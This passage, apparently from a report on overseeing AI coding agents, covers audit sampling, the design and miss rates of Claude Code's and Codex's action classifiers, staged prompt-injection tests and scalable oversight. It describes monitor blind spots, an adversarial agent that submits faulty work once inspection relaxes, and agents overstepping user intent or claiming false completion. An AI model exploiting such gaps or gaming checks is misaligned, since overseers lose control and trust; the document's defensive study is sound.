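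Setting this chance to 90% and solving for n gives n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p). For a 5% fault rate, n is 44.9, so a reviewer has to read 45 changes. Bodkin and colleagues published the first three rows of the table below to plan audits of how well researchers understand their AI-written work. The last two rows use the same formula.

| Fault rate | Sample for a 50% chance of finding a fault | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
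|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

Often the reviewer finds nothing wrong, and the team has to decide how reassuring that is. Surgeons face the same question after a run of operations without complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule of three in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If none of n patients had the complication, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n. If the fault rate is p, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives a p close to 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

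By this rule, finding no faults in a random sample of 300 changes puts the fault rate below about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, only about one in twenty samples of that size would contain no faults. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) applies the rule to proofreading. If 20 pages contain no typos, up to 15% of pages could still have them, and 200 pages without a typo lower that limit to 1.5%.

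The twenty reviewers from earlier sections leave 240 changes a day unread, or 4,800 in a month of twenty working days. If they read 15 of these a day between them, chosen at random, they would have a sample of 300 by the end of the month. This would take 75 hours, an eighth of their reviewing time. If all 300 were sound, their manager could be fairly confident that no more than about 48 of the month's 4,800 changes were faulty. That many faults might be acceptable if they were misaligned buttons, but not if they were leaked passwords.

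The sample doesn't have to grow with the agents' output. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of American listed companies. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, states that the number of items to be sampled from has "virtually no effect" on the sample size unless that number is very small. If the agents produced ten times as many changes, 300 clean ones would still support the same 1% limit. This is the main reason for a team short of reading time to use sampling. But the same 1% limit would then allow ten times as many faults.

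### Why a sample seldom stops a rare harm

Suppose agents submit 10,000 changes, of which 5 are harmful, and reviewers read 200 at random. Each harmful change has a 98% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all five are left out is 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 90%. That gives the reviewers roughly a 10% chance of finding any of them. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one, they would have to read about 3,700 changes, or nearly 9,800 to have the same chance of finding all five.

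Reading a random sample also doesn't make the unread changes safer. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which covers reviewing AI answers before release, gives a formula for the fault rate among unread answers: the original fault rate × (1 − share of faults selected) / (1 − share of answers read). A random 2% of changes contains 2% of the faults on average, so the formula multiplies the original rate by 0.98/0.98 and leaves it unchanged. To lower the rate, reviewers have to pick out faulty changes better than chance would. Meta's risk score put 42% of harmful diffs in the riskiest 10%, so reading that 10% would cut the rate among the rest by about a third.

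Factory inspectors and auditors have long accepted this limit. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, published sampling rules that the Bell telephone companies used for their equipment. They wrote that sampling inspection is not meant to ensure that every piece conforms, and that it may not suit features vital to the product. The PCAOB expects auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, such as a transaction large enough to distort the accounts by itself. A software team following this practice would read every change to its payment system and sample the rest.

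### Acting on what the sample finds

Manufacturers inspect a sample to decide what to do with a whole batch, a method called acceptance sampling. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the American standards institute NIST, gives the example of an army that would have no bullets left to fire if it tested every one. Reading code doesn't destroy it, but inspecting all of it takes too long, which is another reason NIST gives for sampling.

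In Dodge and Romig's procedure, an inspector draws a random sample from a batch and accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. Otherwise he inspects every remaining piece. In one of their examples, a buyer of batches of 1,000 wants at most a 10% chance of accepting a batch that is 3% defective. The inspector can meet this limit by checking 75 pieces and allowing no defects, or by checking 170 and allowing up to two. If 0.45% of pieces are normally defective, the larger sample saves work because fewer good batches fail and need full inspection. He checks an average of 205 pieces per batch with the larger sample, where 4% of these batches fail, and 340 with the smaller one, where 29% fail.

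Dodge and Romig advise against putting pieces made under different conditions in the same batch. For agents, that probably means grouping changes by agent, model and type of task. But a team can't easily hold back a batch of code changes, because later changes build on earlier ones.

A plan that Dodge published in 1943 is better suited to a steady stream. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) describes how it works. The inspector checks every item until a set number in a row are sound, then checks only a random fraction, and goes back to checking everything as soon as he finds a fault. The table below applies Hryniewicz's formulas to a team that reads every change until 50 in a row are sound and then reads one in ten. It assumes that the team notices and corrects every fault in what it reads.

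| Fault rate before review | Share of changes read | Fault rate after review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 59% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% |

The team reads more as the work gets worse, so the fault rate after review never exceeds about 2.2%. But the twenty reviewers can read a third of their changes, which is enough for this plan only while the fault rate before review stays below about 3%. Above that, changes would have to wait for review.

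The 2.2% limit also depends on the fault rate staying the same whether people are reading everything or only a sample. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit when the fault rate changes, but a higher one. Hryniewicz describes the worst case as an "evil demon" who knows which stage the inspection has reached. While people read everything, the demon submits 50 sound changes. Once they start reading one in ten, it submits only faulty ones, and on average nine get through before somebody reads the tenth. Nine faulty changes in every 60 is 15%, about seven times the 2.2% limit.

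According to Hryniewicz, critics call these conditions hardly realistic, which is probably true for a production line. They are more realistic for an agent that can read the project's review rules or see which of its earlier changes drew comments. The fault rate could also rise without any scheming, for instance if developers gave the agent harder tasks once the checks relaxed. A team can reduce the risk of scheming by choosing its sample only after the agent has finished and by hiding the current stage of inspection from the agent.

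The kind of fault matters as well as the number. The PCAOB tells auditors that an irregularity calls for broader consideration than an error does. Likewise, a reviewer should worry more about an agent switching off a failing test than about a slip in a calculation, even though each counts as one fault.

### Sampling some groups more heavily

Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 changes come from an agent that deletes unused code and 1,000 from one that builds new features. A random sample of 300 will include only about 30 feature changes. If all 30 are sound, the fault rate for features could still be as high as 10%. Stratified sampling avoids this by drawing a separate random sample from each group. With 150 changes from each, finding no faults in a group would put its fault rate below 2%.

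The team then has to weight the results by the size of each group. Say it finds 1 faulty deletion in 150 (0.7%) and 9 faulty features in 150 (6%). Adding these up gives 10 in 300, or 3.3%. But deletions make up 90% of all changes, so the overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.7% + 0.1 × 6%, or about 1.2%.

Reviewers can read some changes more often than others, as long as the team knows each change's chance of being picked. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) extends this idea to AI judges. A model estimates the outcome of every task, and people check a random subset chosen with known probabilities. The combined estimate is right on average, even if the model is wrong about the tasks nobody checked. The paper recommends these human audits by default whenever there is a budget for them.

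Random sampling doesn't work if reviewers quietly replace a long change with a shorter one. The PCAOB has a rule for a similar problem in audits: an auditor who can't test an item in the sample should ordinarily count it as a failure. A software team could do the same with changes that its reviewers can't understand.

A sample also can't reveal items missing from the list it came from. The PCAOB's example is that auditors won't find unrecorded debts by sampling the recorded ones. Sampling pull requests won't reveal a file that an agent deleted through the command line, so a team worried about that would have to sample the agent's activity logs.

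Bodkin and colleagues assume in their table that failures are independent, but an agent may repeat one mistake in a hundred changes on the same afternoon. If people sample at random from the whole month, they can still estimate that month's fault rate. If they read everything from one random day, they will probably miss the bad afternoon or greatly overestimate the rate. Even a good estimate for one month may not predict the next month's rate.

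### When the reader misses the fault

Dodge and Romig's calculations assume that inspectors never overlook a defect. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) makes the same assumption about its auditor in its search for the fewest audits that keep uncorrected AI errors below a chosen level. The PCAOB, however, warns that an auditor may fail to recognise misstatements even when examining every item.

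If a reviewer notices only half of the faults in the changes he reads, a 5% fault rate looks like 2.5% to him. He then has to read 91 changes instead of 45 for a 90% chance of finding a fault. If he reads 300 and finds no faults, he can conclude only that the true rate is below 2%, rather than below 1%.

A team can measure its catch rate by planting faults, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted faults, their estimated catch rate is 60%, and the limit after 300 apparently clean changes becomes 3 / (300 × 0.6), or about 1.7%. With only 20 planted faults, though, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

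The result also depends on how hard people look. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested AI reviewers on drafts with planted defects and limited how many lookups they could make per draft. The reviewers caught 32% of the defects with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Each figure comes from only 25 drafts, and people may behave differently. A team that plants defects to test its reviewers should do so during ordinary work, because reviewers who know they are being tested may look harder. It should also vary the defects, because people get better at spotting kinds they have seen before.

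Planting faults without permission causes trouble. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false identities to send faulty changes to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The project's advisory board found that developers had caught or ignored every invalid change, according to Neowin's *Here is Linux Advisory Board's ruling on University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"*. The investigation covered 435 of the university's contributions, and the university later apologised for the extra work.

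The board took this outcome as a sign that review worked, but there were at most five planted faults, and a developer who ignored a change may not have noticed what was wrong with it. Even if developers had recognised all five, they could still be missing up to 45% of such faults, at 95% confidence. A company can avoid deceiving reviewers by telling them in advance that it will plant faults, and can prevent damage by blocking the planted changes from merging.

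Two reviewers can also estimate how many faults they miss without planting any. Suppose A and B read the same changes separately. A finds 20 faults, B finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. B found half of A's 20, so B's catch rate seems to be about 50%, and B's 15 faults should be about half of a total of 30. Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, so about 5 remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

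The method assumes that B is no more likely to find a fault that A found than one that A missed. In practice, some faults are obvious and others are hard for anyone to find. Suppose there are 40 faults, and each reviewer finds 80% of the 20 easy ones but only 10% of the 20 hard ones. Each finds about 18, and about 13 of these are the same. The estimate is 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25 faults. Together the reviewers have found 23, so they would conclude that about 2 remain when there are 17.

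Anthropic's experiment provides real data for checking this method, because the company knew how many dangerous commands it had planted. The testers stopped 143, and the automatic classifier blocked 937, including 137 that the testers also stopped. The method would estimate 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978 dangerous commands, which implies that 35 got past both. The actual total was 1,053, and 110 got past both.

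## Can AI reviewers take the place of human ones?

The twenty reviewers leave 4,800 changes a month unread. The most expensive AI reviewer that Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* cost 12 cents per review, so reviewing all 4,800 would cost less than $600. A team can easily afford that, but it is harder to determine which faults the AI reviewer misses and whether people or other AI reviewers would miss the same ones.

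### Advising, filtering and deciding

An AI reviewer can advise a person, filter proposals for her, or decide alone. An adviser comments on a proposal, and the person, who can also see the proposal, makes the decision. A filter chooses which proposals she sees. A reviewer that decides alone approves or blocks proposals without her. If an adviser overlooks the missing order in the online shop, she may still find it, but if a filter overlooks it, she never sees the change.

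So no person reviews what a filter approves. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a filter for his agents' actions before Claude Code had one. A small model approved the routine 90% and sent anything sensitive to a person on Slack (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). Meta's RADAR handles code changes in a similar way.

An AI reviewer can be more useful if it withholds some of its comments. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the AI reviewer that comments on pull requests at OpenAI. They want it to comment only when the expected saving exceeds the time a person needs to check the comment plus the expected loss from a false alarm. Suppose a fault would take an hour to repair later, a comment takes 10 minutes to check, and the trust lost through a false alarm is equivalent to another 10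 minutes. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves 15 minutes on average (30 − 10 − 5). A comment with a 20% chance loses 6 minutes on average (12 − 10 − 8), so the reviewer should leave it out.

That is sensible if a person is going to read the code anyway. If nobody else reads it, leaving out the second comment means approving a change with a one-in-five chance of a fault. A company that lets its AI adviser approve changes alone would first have to make it more sensitive and accept more false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues warn teams not to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

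In a survey by Newman and colleagues of developers who work with AI advice, 54% said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 35% said that they encountered inaccurate comments that often. Nearly half (46%) worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Most (79%) used AI to understand a pull request, and 23% let it post comments without editing them.

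### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts and decides on one action at a time without a person. Many actions skip its classifier. The agent can freely read and search files, and it can edit files inside the project, where people can review the edits later. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. Some users have set rules that allow whole classes of commands, such as every Python script, but Anthropic suspends those rules in auto mode because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier.

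The classifier makes two passes. The first answers only yes or no and leans toward blocking. The second reasons at more length about any action the first one flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first pass alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the second pass cut this to 0.4%. But the second pass also lets more harm through. In 52 real cases Anthropic collected of an agent going beyond what its user wanted, the first pass alone missed 6.6% and the full classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the full classifier's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

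The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code and skipping safeguards on shared systems. The classifier also has to judge whether the user authorised the action. A user who asks the agent to "clean up old branches" hasn't authorised it to delete branches from the shared server, since she may have meant only the copies on her own computer. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent.

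The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. This prevents the agent's justifications from swaying the decision, and Anthropic found that adding the missing text made the classifier worse at spotting actions that went too far. Claude Code also has an automatic check with the opposite design, in which an evaluator judges from the conversation whether the agent has met a goal set by the user. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that this evaluator can't run commands or open files, so an agent could satisfy a goal like "finish the project" just by claiming to have finished.

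In August 2026, Anthropic described a category of "hard denies", actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. But the rule helps only if the classifier recognises the action. In Anthropic's earlier test, it missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

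When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running unattended, the session ends instead. These limits count only blocks, so they offer no protection in a session where the classifier wrongly approves everything.

Auto mode spread quickly in 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview for one type of subscription and recommended using it in isolated environments. From 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, so users who never change their settings get the classifier instead of the prompts. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, and auto mode remained optional at first for large companies and for customers who reach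 Claude through cloud providers. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on the same three plans the following week.

None of this replaces review of the finished code, and it probably means there is more code to review. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more PRs. The Nuro engineer told Vorwerck that he had left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three PRs waiting.

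### Evidence from real sessions and staged attacks

Besides its experiment with paid testers, Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

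These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the pipeline flags 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have done slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't say how often the pipeline flagged sessions in each mode.

Users also chose their own mode. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on production systems. If many people do this, serious harm will be more common in manual sessions because more of them involve systems where it is possible. Auto mode may still be safer, but the comparison can't establish that.

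In another test, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested the new version on both the shared attacks and others that Anthropic had never seen. Over both sets, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12% of the unseen set too, the new one would have missed roughly 8% (6% still missed plus 2% of the other 88%). So the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks, at least to those Apollo would think of. Anthropic cautions that 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

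A third test provides little evidence of how much the classifier helps, because the models resisted almost every attack without it. Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks off, an average of only 0.09%, or about one in 1,100, succeeded against Anthropic's latest models.

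### OpenAI's auto-review

Trajectory Labs also tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where the automatic reviewer had more attacks to stop. With full access, 19.03% of the attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 5.83% under auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of auto-review before the results came out, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date. Anthropic paid for the test.

Codex normally works in a sandbox, which restricts the files and websites it can use. With OpenAI's Auto-review, when Codex asks to do something outside the sandbox, a second agent decides instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox already permitted 9,280 of them. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found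 a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the reviewer | Reading files, editing inside the project | Anything the sandbox permits |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's commands | Also the agent's visible messages and the output of its commands |
| When the agent has to stop | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
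| Overstepping actions missed in the company's own tests | 17% of 52 real ones | 9.7% of synthetic ones |

Real and synthetic cases may differ greatly in difficulty, so we can't tell from the last row which reviewer is better. The companies made opposite choices about the second row. OpenAI's reviewer can check whether the agent got a file name from an earlier search or made it up, while Anthropic's classifier can't. The drawback is that OpenAI's reviewer reads text that might mislead it.

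In a sample of requests that users had approved themselves, auto-review approved 99.1%. Trębacz and colleagues offer this as a measure of usability, and it shows that auto-review seldom blocks what users would allow. But if some of those users approved requests without reading them, the 0.9% that auto-review denied may include actions they should have stopped.

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that auto-review can approve even high-risk actions if the user has authorised them clearly enough. A user can overrule a denial for one retry, but the reviewer still sees the retry and can refuse again if the policy forbids that kind of action outright. OpenAI's defaults are more cautious than Anthropic's, as its documentation lists the user as the standard approver and auto-review as an option. Trębacz and colleagues say that auto-review isn't a safeguard against a model that deliberately hides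 its intentions.

### Studies of AI code review

Reviewing a PR is usually harder than judging a command, because a fault may lie in how the new code interacts with thousands of lines that the diff doesn't show. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.02 million reviewed PRs from 207 open-source projects. It divided each project's history into the time before AI reviewers, the time when language models commented on PRs, and the time when AI agents used tools to review them.

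Reviews became faster in two of the three groups of projects. In projects that adopted AI agents rapidly, review time fell by 4.5 days from 10.4 days per thousand changed lines. Review time didn't change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on the earlier language models. Dividing by lines can exaggerate the gain when PRs are long, and Zhong and colleagues found that agents tend to help review larger changes. But the speed-up is probably real, because fewer PRs waited more than two days.

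Zhong and colleagues found no improvement in review quality, but they measured the review process rather than the code. They counted "review smells", such as a missing description, a change of more than 500 lines, or one reviewer handling at least half of an author's PRs. In the periods with AI reviewers, 69% to 76% of PRs reviewed only by people had at least one smell, compared with 78% to 94% of those in which AI took part. Most of the difference came from authors who kept getting the same reviewer. A project that runs one AI reviewer on every PR will always have this smell, however good the reviewer is. The study therefore doesn't show whether AI review lets through more defects or fewer.

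The study also shows how easily an agent's advice becomes the decision. When an agent opened the review or several agents took part, an agent commonly posted a summary and a person replied with one short comment. In one case the person wrote that he couldn't reproduce the bug but that the change looked reasonable, and the project merged it with his approval, although the agent had done all the checking.

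Shen and colleagues directly measured how often AI reviewers catch wrong patches, using 90 that coding agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed the original tests of a well-known benchmark, but stricter tests and a later check of every label showed that 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. Three Claude models each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers.

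| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 of 55 | 2 of 35 | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 of 55 | 2 of 35 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 of 55 | 2 of 35 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 of 55 | 3 of 35 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 of 55 | 2 of 35 | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 of 55 | 4 of 35 | $0.008 |

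Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Suppose it reviews 1,000 patches, of which 167 are wrong, about the share that Shen and colleagues found among Django patches that pass the original tests. It would reject 91 of the wrong patches and accept the other 76, and it would also reject 48 correct ones. The share of correct patches among those accepted would rise from 83% to 91%, a useful improvement for $120, but almost one in eleven accepted patches would still be wrong.

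At low effort, models sometimes approved patches silently, without producing any reasoning first. Opus accepted 18 patches this way, and 6 of them were wrong. Every review without reasoning, by any model, ended in approval.

The true catch rates may be higher than these. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test may check something that wasn't in the original request, so accepting them may have been correct. Each setting's acceptance rate was lowest for wrong patches whose failing test clearly checked something in the request, but there were only 6 of these. The patches were also unusually hard to judge, since all had already passed one set of tests. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose product uses an AI reviewer as a gate. They had a reason to hope for good results, which makes their conclusion that no setting is a strong gate more believable.

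### When reviewers miss the same faults

Adding a second AI reviewer might make up for the faults a mediocre one misses. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults and their misses are independent, both will miss the same fault 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

Two reviewers' misses are rarely independent, because some faults are hard for everyone. The correlation ρ measures this. It is 0 if a miss by one reviewer doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, and 1 if both always miss the same faults. If each miss is scored as 1 and each catch as 0, the share of faults that both miss is the average of the two scores multiplied together. That average equals the product of the miss rates plus the covariance of the scores, which is m² + ρm(1 − m) when both reviewers have the same miss rate m.

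With m at 10% and ρ at 0.5, both reviewers miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, of faults. The second reviewer catches only 45% of what the first let through. A weaker but independent second reviewer would do more good. If it missed 20% of faults, and its misses were uncorrelated with the first reviewer's, only 2% of faults would get past both.

Running the same model a second time seems to add very little independent judgment. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the high-effort Opus reviews, none of the verdicts changed, though with so few repeats, up to about 16% of verdicts might still vary. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) pooled eight readings, which together flagged only 33 of 110 defects. Eight independent readings would flag that many if each caught just 4.4% of defects. If a single reading caught more than that, the eight must have flagged many of the same defects.

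Different models from one family can also miss the same faults. Shen and colleagues left two wrong patches out of the sample because of a programming error, and tested them later. All three models accepted both patches at all three effort settings, so a team that ran all nine reviews would have had nine approvals for each wrong patch. If the nine combinations of model and effort missed faults independently at their usual rates, all nine would approve both patches only about once in 20,000 times. But two patches are a tiny sample, and their faults may be so subtle that reviewers of any kind would miss them.

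Shared training data could be one cause. In 107 of the 270 Opus reviews, a memory of Django's official fix seemed to decide the verdict. Opus accepted 71% of the wrong patches in those reviews, compared with 46% in the others. Perhaps a patch that resembles a remembered fix seems right even when it differs in one important detail. An agent that had learned the same fix might write such a patch. Or the patches in those reviews may simply have been harder to judge. The same model, Opus 5.5, also identified the 107 reviews, and it may have the same blind spots in that task as in reviewing.

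At OpenAI, the coding agent Codex and the reviewer that checks its code use the same underlying model, so Trębacz and colleagues looked for signs that the reviewer is more lenient with Codex's code. The reviewer's comments led to code changes 46% of the time on PRs written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on human PRs. On a set of known bugs, cutting the reviewer's thinking budget lowered its catch rate more on Codex's code than on human code. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. The seven-point gap is modest and could have other causes, such as people paying less attention to comments on code they didn't write. But the set of known bugs includes only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it can't reveal faults that both the model and people missed.

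### Making reviewers less alike

These results mostly concern reviewers that share a model, instructions or both, and teams can change that. Giving reviewers tools can also help. Trębacz and colleagues found that a reviewer that could open the whole project and run code caught more critical faults, with fewer false alarms, than one that saw only the diff. Shen and colleagues cite research in which checkers that ran the code and checkers that only read it had different strengths and worked best together. A reviewer that runs the order-history page with 51 orders will see that one is missing, even if the code looks correct.

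Changing a reviewer's instructions can also uncover different faults. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, telling the reviewer to look for whatever the visible tests don't cover raised the number of flagged defects from 33 to 67 out of 110, but it also raised false alarms on correct code from 16% to 36.7%. False alarms accumulate when any one reviewer can veto a change. Two independent reviewers that each reject 6% of correct changes together reject almost 12%, and five reject 27%.

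Requiring reviewers to agree would cut the false alarms, but agreement between similar reviewers is weak evidence. In the same study, some AI-written tests wrongly failed correct solutions. Generating more tests and checking whether they also failed the code did not reliably identify these faulty tests.

Using models from different companies is the obvious next step, though they probably learned from much of the same public code. Developers in Newman and colleagues' survey found multiple passes or several agents very helpful for making AI review more precise, but interviewees said the agents sometimes caught the same issues. Some developers assign each review a particular concern, such as security or performance.

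A person may differ more from an AI reviewer than any other AI would, because she knows things that nobody wrote down. In the same survey, 32% said that at least half the time AI feedback went wrong because it lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. Even a person who catches few faults can be valuable if she catches some that every model misses. She is more likely to do so if she reads the change before she sees the AI's verdict, since people who see an automatic check first tend to rely on it.

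### Who checks the AI reviewer

The easiest records to collect show what the reviewer flagged. OpenAI tracks how often auto-review denies an action and how often users overrule it. It also tracks how many of its code reviewer's comments lead to a change. These figures show when a reviewer raises too many false alarms, but a reviewer that misses half of all faults could still score well on all of them.

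To find bad actions that an AI reviewer missed, someone has to check the ones it approved, and misses can be very rare. In OpenAI's illustration, out of 10,000 actions, auto-review approved 713 and denied 7. If all 7 denials were right and it caught 90.3% of bad actions, as it did in the synthetic test, it would have missed fewer than one on average. A person could read all 713 approvals and find nothing. Planting known faults among the proposals takes much less work. Trębacz and colleagues describe something similar, in which both people and AI tried to get harmful requests approved, and they found cases where auto-review approved commands it shouldn't have.

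Planting faults tests a reviewer only on the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. Reverts, incidents and a random sample of approved changes can reveal other kinds, though more slowly. A team also has to repeat these checks when it changes the reviewer's settings. For example, turning Opus down from high effort to low would save about 8 cents per review but raise the share of wrong patches accepted from 45% to 67%. The share of correct patches rejected would stay the same, so developers would see no extra false alarms to warn them.

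Another model can do part of the checking, but it may make some of the same errors as the reviewer. Anthropic, for example, had a model grade its flagged sessions. Somebody eventually has to establish independently which changes were faulty, and even that is difficult. When Shen and colleagues rechecked their 90 patches with AI help, the three researchers divided up the patches, and one of them ruled on every proposed correction. They changed 11 of the 90 labels. Eight patches that the stricter tests had marked as wrong were acceptable, and three that had passed every test were wrong.

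## Can people judge work they have not read with the help of debate and critique?

Three researchers needed AI help to decide which of 90 patches were wrong, so a team can't expect its reviewers to do the same for thousands. Researchers who study scalable oversight try to check more work with a small amount of human judgement. They have AI systems find the point on which a verdict depends, and ask a person to judge only that point.

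The main methods are critique, decomposition and debate. In critique, a model lists possible faults for a person to consider. In decomposition, helpers check parts of the work and a person checks how the parts fit together. In debate, two models argue over an answer in front of a judge.

Researchers designed debate and critique mainly for training models, with a judge's verdicts as the reward. Through training, verdicts on a sample of answers can change how the model behaves on the rest. But a person approving an agent's proposals needs a verdict on each one, which is much more demanding.

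### Critiques written by a model

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, to point out faults in code. To get code with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had found it in review. They also asked the contractors to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned to write the kind they ranked highly.

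CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. When the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

But CriticGPT also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its critique wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did. They caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT, so they mostly contributed by removing false alarms.

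McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, they showed the answer and the critique to a person, who substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. A second contractor who rated "flawless" answers without critiques gave a substantially lower rating 6% of the time. Part of that gap must come from selection, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

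The contractors could still read the code, and most of it was short. At 50 minutes per answer, the twenty reviewers from earlier sections could together review 36 answers a day. Critique of this kind improves a review, but reviewers still have to read the work.

### Following one branch of an argument

A person who skips most of the reading has to rely on someone else to check the parts. In the online shop, the claim that the order-history page shows every order exactly once depends on smaller claims about the database query, the size of each batch and where the next batch begins. A helper can check each smaller claim, or split it again and pass the pieces on. The person at the top checks only whether the whole claim follows from the smaller ones.

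Recursive reward modelling applies this idea to training. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a hierarchy of models that score AI output, where each level supervises the one below and human judgement is at the top. McAleese and colleagues call critique its first step and say they don't know whether it will work for later steps.

Suppose each claim rests on ten smaller ones, and helpers break a claim down four times. This produces 10,000 claims at the lowest level, which would take a person 167 hours to check at a minute each. If helpers check them instead, the person's verdict depends on every helper having checked properly.

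*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way for a human to judge an answer without checking every claim behind it. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a human judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss. The first agent defends its answer with ten subclaims. The opponent picks one that it believes is false, and the first agent defends that one with ten more. After four choices, only one of the 10,000 possible final claims remains, and the judge checks it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes this as exploring a limited path down a tree whose leaves a human can judge.

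*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a coding agent defends a large pull request against an opponent. The opponent claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding agent traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The opponent disputes one step, which calls a library, and the coding agent cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version is installed, and can decide without reading the pull request.

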